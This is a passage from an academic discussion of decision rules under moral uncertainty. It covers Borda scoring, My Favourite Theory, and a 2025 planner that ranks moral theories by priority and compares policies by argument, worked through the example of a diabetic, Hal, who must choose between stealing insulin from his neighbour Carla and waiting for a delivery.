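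Borda scoring isn't a worst-case rule, because many points under one hypothesis can make up for few under another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that evenly spaced points add cardinal information that an ordinal theory doesn't contain. In the charity example, the step from donating $5,000 to donating $4,999 would count as much as the step from donating $4,999 to bombing a school. Using only the rankings from theories that do measure differences between options is no better, because it discards information that matters on those theories.

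My Favourite Theory avoids both objections by using only the theory the agent is most confident in. Gustafsson and Torpman defend it as a way to make consistent choices over time without comparing theories. But it offers no protection if another theory is true. Hedden illustrates this with someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. The rule favours having the abortion. Gustafsson's later sequential argument also counts against the rule.

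The rule's choice depends on how the agent divides its theories. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in u1 and 40% in u2, and therefore chooses A. If it then splits u1 into two versions that agree about all six options and gives each 30%, u2 becomes its favourite and it chooses C. Minimax rank, like maximin, doesn't have this problem.

### Planners that order theories or compare arguments

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to making automated decisions ethical. The people responsible for a system rank moral theories by priority, and several theories may share a rank. A lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked ones don't settle the choice. The planner finds the undominated policies and then compares them by argument.

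Each possible outcome of a policy provides an argument for that policy. An argument for another policy defeats it under a given theory if the other policy's outcome is better on that theory and the other policy was also better in expectation. The person deciding could then have foreseen that the first policy was worse. A higher-priority theory that favours the first policy blocks this defeat. The planner selects the policy with the lowest *non-acceptability*, which is the sum, over the theories, of the probability of reaching an outcome whose argument is defeated.

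Their main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. Suppose he can either steal some from his neighbour Carla now or wait two hours for a delivery, and each death scores −10. Waiting kills him with probability 0.84, for an expected score of −8.4. Stealing puts both of them at risk and has an expected score of −5. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, and a theory that forbids theft favours waiting. If the theories have equal priority, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because that is the probability of Hal's death, which would give him reason on utilitarian grounds to regret waiting. Stealing has a non-acceptability of at least 1, because it breaks the law whatever happens, so the planner chooses waiting.

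This choice doesn't depend on the units. Counting each death as −10,000 wouldn't change either policy's non-acceptability, since the arguments use only the order of outcomes and of expected scores. But the planner counts a foreseeable death and a foreseeable theft as one objection each, which again compares theories. The rule also adds up objections instead of looking for the most serious one, so it isn't a worst-case rule.

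Giving one theory priority is a more extreme comparison, because no loss under a lower-priority theory can then outweigh any gain under a higher-priority one. Kolker and colleagues ran a longer version of the example with one theory that counts only Hal's welfare and another that counts only Carla's. When the theories had equal priority, the chosen plan had an expected score of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla. Giving Hal's theory priority didn't change these scores, but giving Carla's priority changed them to −10.21 and 0. Adding a ban on theft with equal priority did not change the plan, which still included theft, but raised its non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0.237.

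Kolker and colleagues describe a voting system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in which each theory has a limited budget of votes that is used up as the agent acts. Like normalization, this budget prevents a theory from gaining influence simply because its numbers are large.
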